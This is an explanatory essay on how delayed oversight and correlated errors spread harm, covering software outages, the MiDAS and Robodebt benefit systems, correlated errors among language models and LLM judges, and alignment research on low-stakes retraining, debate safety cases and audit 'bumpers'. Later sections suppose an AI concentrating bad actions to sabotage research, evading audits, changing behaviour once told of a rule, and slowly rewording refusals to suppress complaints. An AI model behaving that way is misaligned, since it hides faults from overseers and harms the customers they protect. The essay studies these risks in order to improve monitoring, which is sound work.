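CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent threat-detection settings to customers without staging them, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One settings file, sent at 04:09 UTC, made computers crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required a comparison with a 21st input, but the program supplied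 only 20. Earlier files and the company's tests had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it and the fault stayed hidden. Even millions more successes under that condition would have provided no further reassurance.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed did not restart. Technicians had to start machines in safe mode and delete the file, GeekWire reported. The company introduced automated repairs three days later, and about 99% of its sensors were online by 29 July. For the affected customers, oversight latency therefore lasted until their machines were repaired. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Even so, airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. The $5.4 billion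 estimate in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a congressional hearing, came from the insurance company Parametrix.

A canary would probably have limited the harm from this fault, since the crashes were obvious and came soon after the file arrived. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, the file would have crashed 85,000 of them. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that Symantec had already begun releasing updates in increments after a similar failure in 2007. CrowdStrike now sends these settings to successively larger groups of machines and waits between groups to collect data.

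Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage that it detected quickly but was slow to diagnose. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software failed. The company's account puts the first failures at 11:20 UTC in one passage and 11:28 in another. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not install a good file everywhere until 14:30. Instant detection would have shortened the outage, which lasted about three hours, by at most eleven minutes.

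Part of the delay came from updating the database in stages. Every five minutes the system produced a new file, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database it used. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, so the team first suspected an attack. Gradual release helps diagnosis only if engineers can see which version produced each failure. The fault also caused harm that was not visible as an outage. On an older version of the routing software, it gave every visitor the score for a likely bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour.

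Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both had a reason to send settings everywhere at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and a staged release leaves most customers unprotected for longer. But on 5 December, another rapid settings change at Cloudflare disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare then concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary and decided to release settings in stages, as it already did with software. It announced in May 2026 that this work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026).

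### Canary rules for AI agents

AI companies have released faulty model updates too. Some agents are harder to test because they revise their own instructions, memory or tools as they work, so a company may have a new version to test every day. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule for deciding which of these revisions to keep.

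The company first freezes the revised agent and tests it on fresh cases. The revision must improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect, and must not be much worse than a fixed reference version in any protected one. The fixed reference keeps small losses from accumulating unnoticed over many revisions. A revision that passes goes into a canary release, which limits its share of requests, the tools it can use, the number of actions it can take and the data it can reach. Someone must have the authority to stop the canary under conditions set in advance. The agent may not revise itself during the canary, because the company would then be watching a different agent from the one it tested.

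Lonkar would set stricter conditions for riskier changes. An agent that only summarises documents can serve some real users. If an agent alters records, Lonkar suggests having it propose actions without carrying them out, or requiring a person to approve them. Restoring the agent's old version does not reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

The statistical guarantee covers the test before the canary, and it assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble real use. It also requires a separate sample to measure how far the automated evaluator overrates the new version. In Lonkar's simulations with an evaluator that strongly overrated new versions, a rule that took the evaluator's scores as accurate accepted at least one harmful revision in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. The proposed rule accepted none, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1% under those conditions.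 But when the separate sample understated the evaluator's bias, the proposed rule accepted a harmful revision in all 3,000 runs. The test also needs a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's examples, the first revision needs about 85,000 observations for each measure, and the hundredth needs about 232,000. Lonkar has not tried the rule on a real agent.

A company can partly test a change before exposing anyone to it by replaying an agent's past work under the proposed rule, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *AGENT-RISK*. If the new rule would have led to the same actions, the log already shows the result. If it would have stopped the agent, the company can work out the consequences, provided the log records whether any harm came before the stop. But if the agent would have carried on differently, the log cannot show what would have happened next. In one experiment, 7,200 logged runs were not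 enough to judge either of two rules that refused risky actions and let the agent try again. The researchers then reran only the cases where the new rules would have intervened, starting from saved copies of the agent's environment. They reached the same decisions as a live test with half as many calls to the agent.

The method assumes that nothing else changes and that knowing about the new rule does not change the agent's behavior. In one experiment, announcing the rule to the agent made the predictions wrong.

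A simple replay would have exposed the refund shop's date fault. Before releasing the update, engineers could have run it on the previous day's 10,000 claims without sending its answers to customers, and found about 600 extra refusals. A replay is less useful if the assistant negotiates with customers, because the log does not show how a customer would have replied to a refusal that the old version never sent.

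## How far automated decisions go wrong together, 2013–2026

Governments were automating benefit decisions before language models could handle a claim, and two of their systems show how far a single rule can spread an error. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud. In Australia, a scheme now known as Robodebt demanded that people repay welfare benefits. Neither needed machine learning. The main fault in both was that they averaged a person's earnings over a long period and applied that average to every week.

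### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS began making fraud findings on 1 October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. The system compared a person's benefit claims with the wages that employers reported for each quarter.
2. If an employer had not listed the wages week by week, the system divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks.
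3. If the person then seemed to have earned wages while receiving benefits, the system sent a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information.
4. If no reply came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if people denied lying but ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for claiming.
5. It demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could go on to take tax refunds and wages.

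Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost their job. MiDAS would record earnings of $400 for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the nine for which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. It would do the same to everyone with uneven earnings whose employer had not reported those earnings by week. Because the system also reviewed the previous six years of claims, some questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts.

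State records list 67,740 people whose fraud cases went through MiDAS in some way. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the agency attributed to the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The better-known 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of just over 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

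A reversal meant the agency could not support its finding of fraud. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The mistaken fraud finding was still expensive for them because the penalty depended on intent.

The reasons for the reversals suggest shared causes. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of reversals among the investigator cases reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The court adds that reviewers overturned every finding that was based on a failure to reply.

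Staff who decided cases used the same decision trees as the computer, so involving them did not make the decisions independent of the rule. The gap between 85% and 44% is a poor measure of what staff contributed, because the two groups of cases differed and the agency's way of separating them is doubtful. The agency attributed 64% of the reviewed findings to the computer alone in 2017, but the court cites another agency estimate of 14.8%.

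Judges who heard appeals were seeing the problem while MiDAS was running. They upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). But the agency usually lost its other appeals too, winning only 21%. If 21% had also been the usual rate for fraud cases, detecting a fall to 8% would have taken about 110 rulings, according to the formula for the fastest possible alarm, with one false alarm allowed per thousand rulings. Nearly 5,000 fraud findings from the MiDAS period were eventually settled on appeal, so an agency that sorted its losses by type would have had enough evidence. But the evidence arrived slowly because the backlog of appeals of all kinds reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

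Claimants sued that month, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August, after 22 months. The US Department of Labor reported in November that the practice had violated federal law.

Repair took much longer. By early 2019 Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). In January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt and were still failing credit checks. For them, the oversight latency continued after the agency switched the system off.

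The errors were hard to repair together even though they shared a cause. The federal judge found strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people basic due process, but refused to let all 67,740 sue as one class because some had received confusing notices, others had received none, and only some had been affected by the averaging rule.

### Australia's averaged debts

Robodebt used the same arithmetic over a whole year. If someone earned A$26,000 between July and December and then claimed benefits while out of work until June, their income was averaged to A$500 a week. According to Austaxpolicy, the "debt" came from the difference between this average and the income people had reported while receiving payments.

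Services Australia, which now runs the benefit system, dates the pilot to early 2015. In July 2016 an online system took over steps that compliance officers had done by hand, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. The department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. The programme affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017, according to *Introduction and background*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report.

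The Australian government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax data. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Every one of these debts was therefore legally an error, although some of the people may have been overpaid.

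Many people had warned the government. Tribunal members struck down averaged debts in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In April 2017 the Ombudsman found that the department had known averaging was risky and used it anyway, as The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, the Senate committee recommended suspending the programme and immediately reassessing everyone with an averaged debt.

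APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the later public inquiry, says the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. By then the online system had been running for about 40 months, roughly 35 of them after that criticism, so most of the latency was response time. More frequent reviews would have achieved little, because several reviewers had already found the fault and none could make the government stop.

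In 2020 the Australian government cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had recovered.

### When many firms use one model

People MiDAS accused could not take their claims to a different unemployment agency. A borrower can apply to another bank, but this helps less if both banks use the same model. Researchers call this shared use of a model algorithmic monoculture.

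Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave society worse off than several less accurate but independent evaluators would. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) restate the argument from the applicant's side, where someone who applies to many firms may in effect get a single try.

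An example shows why firms might still choose the shared model. Suppose staff at each of two banks wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently of the other bank's staff. A vendor offers both banks a model that wrongly rejects only 10%. Every good applicant applies to both banks, and those with two offers choose at random.

| | Good applicants who borrow from bank A | Good applicants who borrow from bank B | Good applicants with no loan |
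| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both banks use staff | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| A uses the model, B uses staff | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| Both banks use the model | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Bank A gains customers by adopting the model, and bank B can then regain a few by doing the same. Once both have it, every individual decision is more accurate, but each bank has fewer good customers than at the start, and the share of good applicants with no loan has risen from 4% to 10%.

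The example depends on the staff making decisions independently, which they would not do if both banks used the same manual. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* attributes an argument in favour of monoculture to Peng and Garg. In a labour market, firms will hire about the same number of people with or without monoculture, and applicants whom every firm likes can choose the job they prefer.

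Training models separately may not prevent joint failures if the models learn from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold give the example of a small group of qualified people who are missing from the training data. Every model trained on those data may reject these people, and retraining with different random settings provides no new information about them. They prove that in such cases only collecting more data makes a joint failure less likely.

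### Do different models make different mistakes?

Automated decisions can be correlated in three ways. Correlation among one system's decisions on different cases, the ρ in the variance formula, affects how many people a fault harms in a day. MiDAS and Robodebt are examples, but their reversal rates don't give a value for ρ, because they measure how often decisions were wrong, not how far the errors occurred together. Correlation between different models on the same case affects whether a rejected applicant has a real second chance elsewhere. Correlation between a model and its reviewer affects how long a fault lasts.

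Correlation between models is the easiest to measure, since researchers can give many models the same test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did this with more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

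| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The percentages are lower on Hugging Face partly because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

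More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes on both leaderboards, even after the researchers accounted for whether models came from the same company. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a company with 2.2 points more. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy was associated with 1.4 points more agreement, and sharing a company with 6.6. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

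The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. The 20% figure measures agreement rather than error, because some applicants were probably unsuitable and 20 perfectly accurate firms would all have rejected them too.

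In Spiro's forecasting study, the errors of the three models on 568 questions also had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, so the models may have remembered the outcomes. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check would not catch a question whose answer only one or two of the models remembered.

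A bigger difficulty is that the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models in a pair face the same outcome, which alone makes their errors similar. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Even if two models' forecasts varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would correlate at 0.86 on questions that turn out yes half the time. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are consistent with models that reason alike, but also with models that are merely uncertain about the same events.

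### How much agreement should anyone expect?

The leaderboard results have a similar weakness. The 33% figure for Helm is based on the assumption that models choose the three wrong options equally often, which is rarely true. If one option draws three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time when both are wrong.

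*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much this matters by reanalysing both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan are well placed to make this criticism, since Garg worked on the leaderboard study and Raghavan on the 2021 argument about monoculture.

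Differences in difficulty between cases can make two models' errors correlate. Suppose each model is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4%. Now suppose that half the cases are easy and neither model gets them wrong, while each gets 40% of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other. Both are then wrong in 8% of all cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, but an analyst who allows for difficulty will find no excess agreement.

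But allowing for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. Analysts usually have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, because any mistake the models shared made the question look hard. As they added other companies' models, more of the agreement among OpenAI's models again appeared to be excess. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so there is no single correct amount of monoculture to measure from a leaderboard.

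If the refund shop uses a second model to catch the assistant's errors, both models are wrong in 8% of cases, whatever the reason. The dispute over the reason matters when the shop tries to reduce that figure. If both models learned the same error in training, a differently trained model could help. If the receipts are unreadable, every model may fail on them, and probably many people would too, so the shop would do better to ask the customer for a clearer copy.

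### When one model judges another

None of these leaderboard comparisons directly measures how well a model reviews another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this separately, by treating one model's answers as the answer key and marking other models against it. The model that supplies the key is the judge. If the judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. If only the judge is wrong, it marks a correct answer as wrong. The judge therefore misstates the other model's accuracy by

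(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the judge is wrong).

Suppose a judge answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the model it marks answers 700 correctly. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, they give the same wrong answer to 10 questions. Suppose instead that the model also misses 90 of the 100 questions the judge gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge to 72 of them.

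| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 10 | 72 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 290 | 228 |
| Correct answers that the judge rejects | 70 | 10 |
| Accuracy according to the judge (true value 70%) | 64% | 76% |
| Share of rejected answers that are really wrong | 81% | 96% |

A judge that shares the model's errors overrates the model by six percentage points and accepts seven times as many wrong answers as a judge that doesn't. But a company that examined only the rejected answers would rate the judge with shared errors higher, because 96% of its rejections are justified. To discover the problem, the company has to check some of the accepted answers.

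In the experiment, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, sometimes most strongly those from its own company. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. A judge that is right on 70% of questions cannot give a model that is right on 90% a score above 80%, because the two can agree on at most the 70% that the judge gets right and the 10% that the model gets wrong. A company that replaces its assistant with a better one but keeps the old judge could therefore see the measured accuracy fall.

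The researchers recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known correct answers. Their results apply most directly to a judge that answers the question by itself. A judge that can look up the delivery date in the shop's records has evidence the assistant may have ignored, so it could catch a mistake it would otherwise have made too.

Human reviewers can lose their independence by consulting the model before they decide. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions that were open on a public forecasting site both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards three models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than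 any of the models, so they had less reason to defer to a model than a reviewer with hundreds of claims to get through.

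## The argument that delay is tolerable when each decision matters little, 2021–2026

Each Robodebt debt was a tiny part of the A$1.76 billion total. If no single decision can do much damage, an organisation might let an AI act, watch what goes wrong and retrain it. In April 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano's post "Low-stakes alignment" turned this idea into a mathematical target for alignment, which means getting an AI to do what people intend.

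### The setting and the target

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The definition excludes situations where an AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources.

The latency k is the number of decisions by which training lags behind deployment, so when the AI makes decision t + k, engineers have trained it on everything up to decision t. The stakes S, which Christiano writes as ρ, are the most that one decision can change the final outcome if the AI makes every later decision well. Delayed consequences count, so if a wrong refusal makes a customer late with the rent, S includes the late fee.

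If the refund shop's errors cost at most $50 each and its training data lag by a day, k is 10,000 and Sk is $500,000. That is the most damage the assistant can do if it gets every decision wrong until the first version that could have learned from those errors. It equals the earlier ceiling sλL, because λL is also the number of decisions made during the delay.

In this section, T is the number of decisions, not the review interval. Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within O(Sk√T), or at most a constant multiple of Sk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

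### Regret

The target comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces it with a game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the penalty is the squared difference. Regret is the player's total penalty minus the total penalty for repeating the best single guess, chosen in hindsight, in every round.

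Over T rounds, a player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever numbers the opponent chooses. For 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 41, or 0.004 a round. The player can still lose a lot if the numbers vary widely, but so would anyone who stuck to one guess.

Christiano's argument turns the harm from an AI's decisions into regret:

1. Imagine that an aligned model makes every decision.
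2. Replace its first decision with the one the AI actually made, and keep the later ones aligned. The outcome gets worse by at most S.
3. Replace the second decision, then the third, and so on. After T replacements the imagined history has become the real one, so the total loss is the sum of the T separate losses.
4. Each of these is the gap between the AI's decision and the aligned one in the situation that the AI faced. Their sum is the AI's regret compared with the aligned model.
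5. Suppose engineers can measure the gaps and train on them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model a little in the direction that would have reduced its loss. If the losses are convex, a condition explained below, and the aligned model stays fixed, the regret is of order S√T when k is 1.

Christiano analyzed only this shortest latency and expected longer ones to behave much the same. The approach is attractive because engineers don't have to foresee every situation. When conditions change, the AI does badly until it adapts, but it does little harm in that time because the stakes are low.

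### What the delay costs

The √T comes from a compromise over the size of each adjustment, η. Let D be the distance from the starting model to the best one, and G the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. Without delay, the regret is at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The first term is large when adjustments are small, because the model learns slowly, and the second is large when they are big, because the model overshoots. The best choice of η gives DG√T. With a delay of k, the model can move by up to kηG between making a decision and learning from it, which adds at most kηG²T. The best choice of η then gives DG√((2k + 1)T), which is of order √(kT). Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, work in a more general setting and likewise separate a learning term that does not depend on delay from a drift term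 that does.

*Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) proves a bound of this order for a constant delay, assuming convex losses, limits on D and G, and at least k² decisions. An older method by Weinberger and Ordentlich, described in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013), does not need the minimum number of decisions. It runs k + 1 copies of a learner in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy's regret is of order √(T/(k + 1)), so their total regret is of order √((k + 1)T).

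Suppose the refund assistant decides a million claims worth $50 each, which takes 100 days. With the constant factors set to 1, the two formulas give:

| | Training lags by 100 claims (14 minutes) | Training lags by 10,000 claims (one day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage possible before retraining, Sk | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Christiano's target, Sk√T | $5 million | $500 million |
| Known result, S√(kT) | $500,000 | $5 million |
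| Known result per claim | $0.50 | $5 |

With a one-day lag, Christiano's target permits a loss of more than $50 million, which is all the shop would lose by getting every claim wrong. The target limits the loss only after k² claims, which would take the shop 27 years. The known result is much tighter. The shop in effect faces 100 one-day blocks, and the loss equals that of getting every claim wrong for √100, or ten, days. Making the lag a hundred times longer raises this loss only tenfold.

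These are worst cases, and delay does the most harm when similar decisions arrive together. Langford and colleagues show that no learner can avoid the √k factor if an opponent sends the same case k times before the learner can respond. They note that similar e-mails and searches do arrive together, for example around holidays. For some simple models, they replace k with αk, where α measures how far the lessons from different cases point in the same direction. If α is 0.01, a one-day lag does the shop no more harm than a 100-claim lag does in the worst case.

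If the cases are independent and come from a source that never changes, delay matters even less. Joulani and colleagues found that delay then adds to regret instead of multiplying it. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports the same contrast for learners that see only the result of the option they chose, and the term added by delay does not grow with T. A shop with such cases could train on old data quite safely. But a faulty update or a new kind of claim changes the source, so these results do not cover the faults that matter most here.

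Delays can also vary between decisions. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of roughly √(T + total delay), where total delay is the sum of the delays for all decisions. If the shop learned the right answer immediately for 99% of its million claims and 10,000 claims late for the rest, the total delay would be 100 million, so the bound would be about the same as for a constant lag of 100 claims.

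### The convexity assumption

A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of two models never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Neural network losses are not convex. Swapping two of a network's internal units along with their connections leaves its answers unchanged, but averaging the parameters of the original and swapped networks usually gives different and worse answers. The proof therefore does not apply to the AI systems Christiano had in mind.

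Christiano acknowledged this and gave a heuristic reply. He argued that if training cannot find the best possible network, aligned and misaligned models are both handicapped, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any good alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what the regret argument needs. The experiments he knew of were consistent with this reply.

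*Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) offers partial support. It proves that average regret over T rounds can shrink like 1/√T without convexity, provided the learner has a procedure that finds the best model for past data. Without that procedure, the problem is computationally hard. The paper also observes, without proof, that ordinary training seems to come close to such a procedure for deep networks.

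A different problem, raised by one reader of Christiano's post, is that the best model training can find may be worse than whatever an organisation would use instead. For example, if a shop's clerks outperform every available model, the shop gains little from knowing that its assistant has low regret relative to the best of them.

### Irreversible decisions, wrong objectives and small pieces

If one decision can be ruinous, as with the immediate harm described earlier, S is enormous and the target is useless. Christiano divided alignment into low stakes and catastrophes, and started with low stakes because he could define that part precisely and expected progress on it to help with catastrophes. He did not claim that real situations are always low-stakes.

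Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show why ordinary regret guarantees fail when errors can be catastrophic. Most of these guarantees assume that a learner can recover from any mistake, and they rely on the learner trying every kind of behaviour. A regret of √T over a million decisions permits 1,000 errors, which is a low average rate but a terrible result if each error is a catastrophe.

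Researchers have proved that, in general, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if how the mentor decides is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal, in which total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the time horizon grows. Asking for help amounts to getting approval before acting, at least in unfamiliar cases.

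A second objection is that retraining teaches the AI whatever its trainers reward. If the shop's reviewers use the wrong date rule, each round of training makes the assistant apply it more reliably. Christiano agreed, and chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate this problem. His argument assumes a perfect objective, and he concluded that finding a good one is the main remaining difficulty.

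*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, adds a term for decisions that stay wrong even after successful training. If these are a share ε of all decisions, the loss is of order Sk√T + SεT. The new term grows in proportion to T, and faster retraining does not reduce it. With ε at 1%, these errors cost the refund shop $500,000 over a million claims, as much as the known result allows for a 100-claim lag. Over 100 million claims they cost $50 million, while the cost of the lag rises only to $5 million.

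Harm can also build up through small steps that nobody understands. Christiano himself imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and argued that an AI could still cause great trouble there if people could not tell what the steps were for. For example, a refund assistant might gradually reword its refusals so that fewer customers complain. Reviewers could find each new wording acceptable, but after a year the shop would have lost complaints as one of its main warnings. Christiano replied that low-stakes alignment has to solve this problem too. The objective must penalise such steps, which probably requires using the AI's own knowledge of their effects.

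Buhl and colleagues try to limit accumulation directly. They imagine an AI researcher that works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours before its developers reset everything. The developers keep retraining it on the results of debates, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The developers then estimate how many bad actions the AI would have to take to sabotage the research, and how likely it is to take that many in one session.

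The likelihood of sabotage depends heavily on whether bad actions are correlated. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions and the AI takes 1,000 actions per session, of which 0.1% are bad on average. If the bad actions are independent, about one session in nine million contains ten or more. An AI that concentrated them could take ten in every tenth session and none in the others, with the same average. Developers therefore need to limit the error rate in each session and prevent sabotage from continuing across resets. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques cannot yet support a strong safety argument of this kind, partly because an AI might deliberately avoid exploring behaviour that training would reward.

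### Is the low-stakes problem solved?

One later reviewer of Christiano's post, who had grown more optimistic about alignment, judged that existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes version of the problem solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers feared, but that the hardest problem remains untouched. It quotes the view that researchers have been working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

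These views are partly compatible, since the hardest problem includes catastrophes, which the low-stakes setting excludes. But superhuman models would make the low-stakes problem harder too. If people cannot tell which decisions are wrong, ε rises, and no retraining schedule makes up for that. The optimistic view also depends on somebody acting on the evidence, which the Australian government was slow to do with Robodebt.

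In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman of Anthropic made a related case for catching and correcting misalignment early. He compared the method to the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in many ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. Once the model passes, they release it and keep monitoring, and if they see a new warning sign, they look for the cause again.

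Bowman's plan assumes that if an early human-level system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique can reveal this before the harm happens. The delay before review may then be long, provided it ends before the first such harm. The plan does not assume that every decision is low-stakes.

Bowman expects that half a dozen largely independent tests would be enough. If six independent tests each miss 20% of misaligned models, only about one in 16,000 misaligned models gets past them all. Adding tests does not help against a model that can evade all of them, just as adding reviewers does not help if they share a blind spot. The essay says there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught, though nobody can count the cases that every test missed.

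Repeating the loop also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, developers need about two attempts to get a pass, and 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts produce a misaligned model, developers need about five attempts, and 47% of the models that pass are misaligned. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes, even if the tests still work as well as they did at the start. The tests may also get worse, because each adjustment can remove the warning sign without fixing its cause. Bowman thinks that excellent and varied tests might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, while two or three tests could fail after a handful. He also expects the plan to become less reliable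 once models are much better than people at reasoning about safety, because they might get past the tests in ways no human tester had thought of.

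## Statistical monitors for deployed models, 2021–2026

Christiano's argument assumes that engineers eventually learn how good each decision was, but finding out costs money. The refund shop sees every claim and answer for free, but it learns whether a refusal was wrong only if an employee spends three minutes checking it or the customer complains, perhaps weeks later. Statisticians call such a verdict a label. Since 2021 they have designed monitors for AI models that limit false alarms even when labels are few or late.

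### Harmful changes and harmless ones

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed testing whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Monitoring only the inputs requires no labels, but many of the alarms it raises would be needless, because a model can often handle unfamiliar cases well. In the proposed test, engineers use labelled test cases to calculate the highest plausible error rate before release. After release, they calculate the lowest plausible error rate and update it with every new label. The alarm goes off when the lowest plausible rate after release exceeds the highest plausible rate before release by more than the tolerance.

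The engineers also choose δ, the highest acceptable chance that the monitor will ever give a false alarm. The guarantee holds if cases are independent, even if the mix of cases keeps changing.

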